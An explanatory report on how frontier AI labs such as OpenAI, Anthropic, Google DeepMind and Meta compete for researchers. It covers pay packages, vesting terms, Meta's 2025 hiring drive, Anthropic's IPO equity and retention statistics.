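# Talent concentration and pay competition among frontier AI labs

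## Whom do frontier AI labs compete for, and how are these people paid?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. A handful of these companies compete for a small group of researchers and engineers who know how to build such models, and since 2025 journalists have reported offers to individuals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the richest companies can outbid everyone else for these people, the field could narrow to a few labs. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists talent among the scarce inputs that push this market towards monopoly. But researchers, unlike data centres, can resign, and some have left to found rivals. Whether the scarcity of top researchers pushes the industry towards a few labs depends first on who these people are, why there are so few of them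 and what their pay consists of.

### Employers and roles

The main employers are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging two research groups; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), and former OpenAI leaders helped found more recent startups such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

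The labs want research scientists, who devise new methods and design experiments; research engineers, who turn those methods into working code and run the training; and infrastructure specialists, who keep thousands of chips working together. The first two jobs overlap so much that OpenAI advertises them as one. Its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* lists a salary of $295,000 to $555,000 a year, plus stock, for work on the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. Research also depends on infrastructure work. According to OpenAI's *Research Infrastructure Engineer, Training Systems*, better tools allow experiments that "would otherwise be too slow, brittle, or difficult to express". That job pays $295,000 to $380,000 a year, plus stock.

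Labs hire specialists for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic's pretraining engineers debug everything from faulty hardware to the model's behaviour as it learns, and they are on call on evenings and weekends during launches. Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* lists a range of $350,000 to $850,000 in San Francisco. *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* lists base pay of £250,000 to £435,000, plus stock.

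These specialists are a minority of the staff. The job site Simplify lists OpenAI and Anthropic at 5,001 to 10,000 employees each, in its entries for OpenAI's *Research Infrastructure Engineer* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer*. In late 2023 OpenAI had 770 people and Anthropic 300, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information. Labs can evidently hire thousands of people in three years, but they have trouble finding people who have already trained a frontier model.

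### Why supply responds slowly to pay

Higher pay draws trainees into AI, as it does in most trades, and after some years there are more workers. But the experience that frontier labs value most comes late in a career and is available in few places. People learn to manage a very large training run by taking part in one, and such a run needs an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that a lab buys or rents to train, test and run its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of that will go on serving customers rather than on training, but very few organisations, and no universities, could sign contracts on anything like that scale.

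Nearly everyone with experience of frontier training got it at one of the labs, and most of them still work for one. When a lab raises its offer, it hires an experienced person from a competitor, which leaves the industry's total unchanged. The total grows only when someone hires newcomers and gives them time to work through a training run or two.

Much of what the newcomers lack is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work, such as knowing which training choices fail. This knowledge is hard to write down and leaves with the person. Companies seldom publish their failures, but Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one frankly. Hugging Face, which hosts and publishes open AI models, was training a language model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its engineers used tensor parallelism, which splits each of the model's layers across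 several chips. Before training starts, each chip fills its share of the model with random numbers, which should differ from chip to chip. By mistake, all the chips used the same random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates such numbers.

The run didn't crash, but the model learned less well than it should have, and the team had trained it on 1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) before finding the cause and starting again from zero. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reproduces the fix, which adds each chip's number to the seed. Anyone can now copy that fix, but the judgement that a healthy-looking run is underperforming is much harder to copy. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, the team caught the fault only because it was rigorously comparing the model's progress. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, who co-wrote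 the playbook, adds that most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper.

Experience with small models does not fully prepare a team to train larger ones. Marin, a project that develops its models in the open, scaled up a recipe from 8 billion parameters to 32 billion. Around step 70,000 of the larger run, the model's error began to jump. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the engineers tried limiting the size of each update, skipping suspect steps, rebuilding the internal state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and switching to a different optimizer. None of this helped, and they had to change the model's design. Marin's own retrospective noted that most of the smaller recipe had carried over and that the notable exception was this instability, which a team working only at 8 billion parameters would not have encountered.

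Both examples come from models far smaller than those of the frontier labs, which do not publish comparable diaries. Anthropic tells applicants for its pretraining jobs that the institutional knowledge they build "will compound in ways that can't be easily transferred". That is a recruiting pitch, and the same advertisements ask staff to document their debugging methods and lessons learned, so the company must think that some of this knowledge can be written down.

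New people can also enter the talent pool. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) taught part of the craft in a course session at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with about half an hour on starting a training run and an hour on keeping it going through crashes. Anthropic will consider deep expertise in large distributed computer systems in place of hands-on model training. In March 2026 OpenAI advertised for an early-career research group at a base salary of $295,000 (*Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, 2026). The supply of experienced people does grow, but only as fast as the labs can train them, and rivals can raise their offers much faster than that.

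### What a pay package contains

Salary is a small part of pay for the most sought-after people, and most of the value in a very large package is stock. A signing bonus is a one-time cash payment for joining, which the employer can often reclaim if the person leaves early.

An employee's stock grant vests over several years, commonly four, meaning that the employee comes to own it in instalments. Traditionally, nothing vests during the first year, and then the first 25% vests at once. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes this one-year "cliff" as a way for startups to retain staff. Competition has led some AI labs to loosen the restriction. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it in December, and xAI reportedly made a similar change in between, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025).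 Employees who leave early now keep more of their stock, so joining is less risky and leaving costs them less.

Employees who resign forfeit their unvested stock. A new employer therefore often has to replace it, and that part of the offer makes up for a loss rather than giving the recruit a raise. Employers record an expense for the stock they grant, called stock-based compensation, which can differ widely from what the shares are later worth. OpenAI expected this expense to reach $6 billion in 2025, Nusca reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

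Employees paid in shares also need a buyer to turn them into cash. Employees of Google and Meta can sell vested stock on the exchange on any trading day. Employees of private labs usually depend on sales that the company arranges, in which outside investors buy their shares at an agreed price. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its ordinary shares had never had a public market. By then, some of its employees had sold part of their holdings privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

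All this makes a headline figure hard to read. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, citing the magazine WIRED, gave the top of Meta's offers in 2025 as $300 million over four years. Suppose that a researcher accepts a package of that size. The terms here are invented and do not describe any actual contract:

- a salary of $1 million a year, or $4 million in all;
- a signing bonus of $16 million, repayable on leaving within a year;
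- $160 million of stock that vests over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest in equal quarterly instalments;
- $120 million of stock that vests at the end of the fourth year, and only if the company meets certain targets.

The stock figures use the share price on the grant date. If the price changes in the table, it changes soon after that date and then stays constant.

| What happens | Cash kept | Time-vested stock | Performance stock | Total |
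|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays four years, company meets targets, share price unchanged | $20m | $160m | $120m | $300m |
| Stays four years, company misses targets, share price falls 40% | $20m | $96m | $0 | $116m |
| Leaves after 18 months, share price falls 40% | $17.5m | $36m | $0 | $53.5m |
| Leaves after 11 months | $0.9m | $0 | $0 | $0.9m |
| Stays four years, company meets targets, share price doubles | $20m | $320m | $240m | $580m |

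Only $20 million of the $300 million is independent of the share price and the targets, and even that requires the researcher to stay. If the time-vested stock had arrived quarterly from the start, instead of after a first-year wait, someone leaving after 11 months would have kept $30 million of it at the original price. If the researcher gave up $40 million of unvested stock at the old employer, the gain from moving is at most $260 million in the first case. The headline figure can also be too low, as in the last row. The offer, the accepted contract and the money a person finally receives are separate amounts, and the last can't be known until years after the news story.

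### History: pay and recruitment before 2025

Technology companies were bidding for AI researchers more than ten years before the offers of 2025. In January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, a London startup. It did not give a price, but press reports put it between $400 million and $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP report. DeepMind had about 50 staff and no product on the market. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, estimated that about a dozen of the staff were experts in the field. He thought there were only about 50 such experts in the world. At the lower reported price, Google paid about $8 million per employee, though the money went to DeepMind's shareholders and was not a wage. Peter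 Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, compared the seven-figure salaries of deep learning experts with those of some first-year NFL quarterbacks.

OpenAI's early pay is better documented because it started as a nonprofit and had to disclose its highest salaries in its tax filings. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported from the 2016 filing that Ilya Sutskever, its research director, had earned more than $1.9 million, and Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March 2016, more than $800,000. Much of this came from one-off bonuses. According to the form's data on Siviq, a site that republishes such filings, Sutskever received a base of $900,000 and a bonus of $1 million, and Goodfellow a base of $208,243 and a bonus of $600,000. High pay went to a few people and not to the staff in general. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, received about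 $181,000 in all, less than a tenth of Sutskever's total.

These sums were actually paid, so they are better evidence than most later figures, but they understate market pay at the time. As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not offer stock, and Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times as much. Elsewhere in the industry, specialists with little or no experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. The business has changed greatly since 2016, when, according to the same filing, OpenAI spent about $7.1 million on pay and benefits and $2.3 million on cloud computing.

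Estimates of the talent pool from those years vary widely. Element AI, a Canadian lab, estimated in 2018 that 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research, about double the number a year earlier. The gap between that figure and Bengio's 50 reflects real growth but also a much looser standard. Any claim that AI talent is scarce depends on how strictly talent is defined, and the very high offers go to people who come close to meeting Bengio's stricter standard.

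Many of the recruits came from universities. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) examined whether such cases were typical in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, using the affiliations on about 786,000 research papers published between 2000 and 2020 to reconstruct careers. They found a growing net flow from academia to industry, especially from elite institutions to large technology companies. Researchers in deep learning and those whose work had more impact were the most likely to move. The method misses anyone who stopped publishing after the move, so it may well understate the flow into the more secretive companies.

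Companies attracted researchers with more than pay. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had won Hinton over by offering to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. But each researcher who left a university was one fewer potential teacher for new researchers. Bengio, who stayed in Montreal, planned to increase the number of his graduate students from four to 15 in 2014, partly with grants from companies that foresaw a shortage of people to hire.

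## How far has pay risen, and what did Meta's 2025 hiring drive achieve?

In 2014 a leading expert in deep learning could already earn a seven-figure sum. In the summer of 2025 Meta reportedly made nine-figure offers. It was trying to recover from the "tepid reception" of Llama 4, the language model it had released that April (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took charge of recruitment himself, keeping a list of the researchers he wanted, contacting them directly and hosting some of them.

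### Whom Meta hired

Meta's most expensive move was a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as chief AI officer, along with members of his team. The money bought a stake in a working business as well as Wang's services, so it does not measure his pay.

In June 2025 Zuckerberg formed Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that combined Meta's basic AI research with its AI products. Wang led it with Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-sharing site GitHub. Daniel Gross left as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence to run Meta's AI products. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zuckerberg also agreed to buy the venture capital firm Friedman and Gross had founded.

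The same article reported at least 16 scientists and engineers among the early recruits. Ten came from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Google lost Jack Rae, a technical lead on pretraining; Johan Schalkwyk, a specialist in speech recognition; and Pei Sun, who had worked on its Gemini models. Others came from Anthropic and Apple. Several of the recruits had helped train frontier models.

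Three of the OpenAI recruits, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had left Google DeepMind only in late 2024 to open OpenAI's office in Zurich. They had worked for three frontier labs in less than a year. The Decoder (2025) reported that when Zhao and three colleagues followed them, an OpenAI engineer called it a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted. The engineer was disappointed that OpenAI's leaders had not kept them.

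### What Meta offered

The best-known figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. He said on a podcast in mid-June 2025 that Meta was offering many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Altman was in a position to hear about such offers, but he also had an interest in how people saw them. The Decoder suggested that he might have been trying to disrupt Zuckerberg's recruiting by pushing up the price.

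In a leaked recording of an internal meeting, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's remarks "dishonest". He told staff that Meta's very large offers went to a few people in leadership roles and were not simple cash bonuses. WIRED reported that he said some new hires had received offers of $100 million in total compensation. Beyer wrote that he had not received a $100 million signing bonus, but he was describing only his own contract. Altman had spoken of offers, and most people who received one may have turned it down.

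WIRED, which had reported the packages of up to $300 million, put the first year's pay at more than $100 million. Sources with direct knowledge of the deals told WIRED that at least ten such offers had gone to OpenAI employees. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the report false and said people had "misrepresented" the company's packages "all over the place". According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, none of the scientists and engineers who had joined by then had been offered $300 million, so WIRED's top figure, even if right, is not what Meta agreed to pay them.

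The reports also conflict on vesting. WIRED described stock that employees would own immediately. Bloomberg reported that Meta usually tied the stock to performance and that the stock could take longer than the customary four years to vest. Both accounts may be true of different contracts. A recruit who left after a year could keep a very large sum under the first kind of contract, but would lose most of the reported total under the second.

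The evidence is better for Ruoming Pang, who had run the team behind Apple's own AI models, because it concerns a named person and a deal he accepted. Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay him $200 million over several years, more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. That figure is the value of the package at signing, not the money he received. If the term was four years, the package came to $50 million a year. At the time, Meta's best-paid research engineers earned up to $440,000 in base salary, which stock and bonuses could double or triple, according to Lutz. On the four-year assumption, Pang's deal was worth nearly 40 times the most those engineers could earn in a year, about $1.3 million.

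### The case of Andrew Tulloch

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, an engineer and researcher who left Meta for OpenAI in 2023 after 11 years and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 Meta tried to rehire him with an offer that The Wall Street Journal reported could be worth as much as $1.5 billion. The total depended on top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price, according to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a summary of the Journal's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Meta disputed the figure, and Tulloch turned the offer down.

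A few months later, Tulloch joined Meta on undisclosed terms. Later coverage sometimes confused the offer he refused with the one he accepted. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) describes a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. But Tulloch refused the offer of that size, and the one he accepted could have been larger or smaller.

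On 9 September 2026, about eleven months after joining Meta, Tulloch told colleagues that he was leaving but did not say where he was going. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his exit until Meta launched Muse, its new family of open models and an AI assistant, which it announced on 8 September. With a traditional one-year cliff, he would have left with none of his new stock, but he may have negotiated much better terms. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether he left with hundreds of millions of dollars or a small fraction of that.

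### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI had lost more people to Meta than any other lab had, and its executives moved to raise pay. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that executives were "recalibrating" compensation and looking for other ways to reward the most valued employees. Bosworth said Altman was making counteroffers to keep people from leaving for Meta.

Meta's hiring drive was not the only cause of OpenAI's rising costs. The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors its stock-based compensation grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion. That was 119% of its revenue for the year, and it came before the drive began. OpenAI later expected $6 billion for 2025, about a third more. The company projected that this expense would fall to 45% of revenue in 2025 and to less than 10% by the end of the decade, as revenue grew rapidly.

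Competition for staff was already strong enough in the spring to make OpenAI loosen its vesting terms. It first shortened the wait for new employees' stock two months before Meta formed its new division. Its decision in December to drop the wait altogether looks more like a response to Meta.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees. Matching one person's outside offer gives every colleague a reason to seek one. Amodei's policy avoided that problem but risked losing anyone for whom the money was decisive. Anthropic's pay was still by no means low.

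### What Anthropic spends on its staff

The reports about Meta's offers concern a few dozen people at most and rest largely on unnamed sources. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, covers everyone on the payroll. Its figures are much more reliable than those in leaked offers because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

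Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic attributed the increases in both stock and cash compensation to its larger staff, so the growth in the total is not evidence that pay per person rose by anything close to sixfold.

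Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter. Kabir divides this by three months and 5,300 people to get an average of $106,920 per person per month, or about $1.3 million a year. The true average was probably a little higher, because 5,300 was the headcount on the last day of the quarter and Anthropic was growing fast.

This average covers sales staff, lawyers and recruiters as well as scientists, and most of it is stock. Stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so it must have made up at least 60% of the $3.152 billion. The $350,000 to $850,000 in Anthropic's advertisement for pretraining engineers is a better guide to a specialist's salary. Even so, Anthropic now spends as much on its average employee as the seven-figure pay that only a few experts in the industry received in 2014.

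Anthropic could afford this because its sales grew even faster. Personnel expenses fell from about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026 to about 10% in the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion.

These expenses are a poor measure of how rich the staff have become, because a later rise in the share price generally doesn't change the recorded cost of a stock grant. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

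Anthropic's final prospectus shows that employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest. At the offer price of $83, exercising an option would bring a gain of about $80 a share before tax. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued the options and stock units together at $83 a share, before tax and the cost of exercising the options.

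That averages $43.9 million per employee, but the prospectus does not show how the awards are divided among individuals. The restricted units, worth about $85 billion at the offer price, had not yet met their service condition. Employees must stay to collect them, so a rival may have to compensate anyone it hires for what they would lose by leaving.

Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cited estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees held more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million each. These estimates come from a model, not individual records. If they are even roughly right, several hundred current and former Anthropic employees have gained, on paper, as much as Meta reportedly offered its most sought-after recruits.

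Anthropic's employees can sell only some of their shares for now. The prospectus allowed current and former employees, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders to sell a combined total of up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. An earlier version of the filing had capped these sales at 10% of the group's restricted holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares, not all of them held by staff, become available on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and others will follow after the company's results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives these dates and warns that the extra supply could push the price down. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 9% to $88.30 on their second.

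### What Meta gained

Meta's drive brought in people who knew how OpenAI and Google train their models. It is harder to tell how well the company has kept them, because Meta does not publish the share of its 2025 recruits who are still there after a set time. News coverage gives a skewed picture, since it reports departures like Tulloch's, which drew attention because of the money involved, but not the recruits who quietly stay.

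Meta's later hiring has had mixed results. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined from OpenAI in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), so Meta could still attract well-known researchers a year after the first wave. But it also hired a team from Virtue AI, an AI safety startup, in late June 2026 and let the team go about three months later. A Meta spokesperson said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*), and Stone blamed a clash of working styles (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*).

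Meta's models appear to have recovered from the setback of Llama 4. By September 2026 the company had released competitive models and a very cheap coding agent, according to 凤凰网, and it had just launched an agent that can send emails and shop online for its user. However, "competitive" is a journalist's judgement rather than a test score, and it doesn't imply that Meta leads the other labs.

The new researchers were also only one of several changes at Meta. The company plans to spend more than $600 billion on AI in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Even if each of the 16 early recruits had received $300 million, a figure that Meta denies and that is almost certainly too high, the total would be $4.8 billion, less than 1% of the planned spending. Adding the whole Scale AI investment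 would bring it to about 3%. Better models might come more from the extra compute or the new management than from the new researchers, or from a combination in which no single change would have achieved much alone.

Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it trained Llama 4, yet the model disappointed. This suggests that the company lacked something other than compute. It may have lacked experienced researchers, but poor data or muddled management could have had the same effect, and Meta set about changing all of these at once. Which of these was to blame may not have mattered much to Zuckerberg, because with a budget of $600 billion, even the most expensive recruits had to improve the results only slightly to be worth their pay.

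## Which labs are gaining researchers, and which are losing them?

Meta drew its 2025 recruits largely from OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic, which refused to match Meta's offers, has done better at attracting and keeping researchers. The broadest evidence comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the results in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

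Zeki compiled its data in August 2026 from public information. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that some labs give to both researchers and engineers. It left out managers, executives, interns and staff who deal with customers. It also missed people with no public profile, so the true number of people in these jobs is probably higher.

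The study's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires for each person who leaves. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

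DeepMind is still growing, but it no longer dominates recruitment even in its home region. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Its rivals were expanding there, so its share could have fallen that far without DeepMind hiring fewer people.

DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound) over the past year, although Nolan describes a net loss. In Zeki's data, these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left but only 15.6% of those who joined. However, DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left. For every 100 people who left, about 19 of them specialists, it hired about 200, about 31 of them specialists.

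Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 researchers credited on the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had left within five years, or 45%. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that nearly half of engineers at the technology companies it covers leave within four years. The AlphaFold team lost people at an ordinary rate, but those who left include its best-known member, John Jumper.

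### Why the counts disagree

In May 2025, Anthropic had a higher retention rate than DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, according to SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles and other public data. Among people hired at least two years earlier, Anthropic still employed 80% at the end of their second year, compared with 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

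Meta looks much weaker in a third set of figures. People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles, counted 778 research scientists who joined Meta in the year to August 2026 and 785 who left, a net loss of seven. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), which reports the count, warns that such self-reported data can show only the direction of differences between companies. A year earlier, SignalFire had found that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

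| Compiler and measure | People counted | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeki, hires per departure | Research and advanced engineering staff | 2025 (DeepMind: third quarter of 2026) | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 | 3 |
| SignalFire, hires per departure | Engineers | Year to August 2025 | – | – | – | 2 |
| People in AI, hires per departure | Research scientists | Year to August 2026 | – | – | – | 0.99 |
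| SignalFire, share still employed after two years | All employees | 2023–24 | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |

All three figures for Meta's hires per departure could be right, because they cover different jobs and different months. The year covered by People in AI includes the layoffs Meta announced in October 2025, which hit its long-standing research group, FAIR, so some of the 785 people who left did not choose to. People in AI also put Meta's yearly loss at about 19% of its research scientists, which implies a pool of roughly 4,100. But after the layoffs, all of Meta Superintelligence Labs had just under 3,000 employees, according to R&D World. People in AI's count must therefore include many scientists in other parts of Meta, so it is poor evidence about the team Zuckerberg assembled.

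Ratios of arrivals to departures also favour fast-growing companies. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 employees and lose 15. One grows by 150%, so it has to hire 165 people, and its ratio is 11 to 1. The other grows by 27%, so it hires 42, and its ratio is only 2.8 to 1, although its staff are no more likely to leave.

Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. At these rates, Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires to each departure would mean that it lost about 7% of its starting headcount in a year, and OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 to 1 would mean that it lost about 21%. This estimate is rough because it applies average growth over several years to the ratios for 2025, but it suggests that growth does not explain all of Anthropic's lead.

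It is too early to call Anthropic's staff loyal, though. According to People in AI, its research staff grew by about 150% in a year, and the median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. Nearly three-quarters had joined within the past 12 months. If nobody had left, that growth would have made newcomers only 60% of the staff. The higher share means that roughly 30% of the earlier researchers must have left or changed job titles, far more than Zeki's ratio implies.

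SignalFire's retention rate avoids some of this distortion because it is measured over a fixed period after people join. But it covers all employees, including those in sales and administration, and the figure for Meta covers the whole company. The Anthropic employees in the sample had joined by early 2023, when the company was tiny. SignalFire's figures for moves between companies also depend on company size. In late 2023 OpenAI had about two and a half times as many employees as Anthropic, so more people would have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way even if staff at both were equally likely to switch. The size difference explains part of the 8-to-1 ratio, but not most of it.

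### Where well-known researchers went in 2026

The departures that made the news in 2026 mostly fit Zeki's figures, though Zeki leaves out executives and so may not have counted them. On 17 June Noam Shazeer, a Google vice-president who jointly led the Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Two days later Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 5% the following Monday, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the two departures. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

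Others left Google to start companies. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, announced in August that he was founding Discovery Loop to automate scientific and engineering research. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with him. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing. Google will therefore share in any profits. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and is now valued at $5.1 billion.

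Money on that scale does not guarantee that a startup keeps its founders. Within about a year, four people who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati had ended up at four different frontier labs. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, but by September Zoph had moved to Google and Metz to Meta, according to 凤凰网. Lilian Weng left the startup in late July, saying that the role was harming her health, and The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, who had gone to Meta, later left it for Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026).

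Young labs struggle to match the cash that larger companies offer, and recruits may see the labs' stock options as riskier than shares in Google or Meta, as Fortune (2026) explained after the January departures. But young labs can still attract staff. The Information reported that more than 50 people had recently left Musk's AI company and that Thinking Machines was among the firms hiring them.

Chinese companies have seen similar turnover, but more of the people leaving them are moving away from frontier models. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's large internet companies in the past year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model-building unit, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Lin Junyang, who had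 led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, founded an AI agent company. Many other founders also chose to build applications, and a recruiter told Tech Planet that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. The recruiter also said that DeepSeek and Moonshot, startups that build leading models, had kept their staff much better than the internet companies.

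### Why researchers leave

Google employees who spoke to Fortune gave several reasons for the departures, including money. One described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", which had not yet listed their shares. Early employees of a private lab can get rich if its valuation multiplies, but Google is already so large that its shares are unlikely to grow as much. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google has paid some staff large bonuses to stay.

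Anthropic can no longer offer stock at a price set before its listing, so some of this attraction should now shift to OpenAI, which has postponed its listing to 2027. Amodei might welcome the change. A source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Some researchers also want to earn as much as they can soon, because they expect AI to take over more of their work and weaken their bargaining power.

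Some researchers have left labs over matters of principle. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Alex Turner, who worked on safety at DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 over a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal. Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use, which may have made it more attractive to researchers who shared these objections. But one of its own researchers resigned in September out of fear that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build something they could not control.

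DeepMind's academics also lost some freedom to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its internal reviews and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. A former engineer told Fortune that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, linked the publication rules to DeepMind's weaker recruitment, but the two could have coincided by chance. The rules are also a poor explanation for moves to OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep much of their own work secret, but a better one for why people such as Silver would want their own companies.

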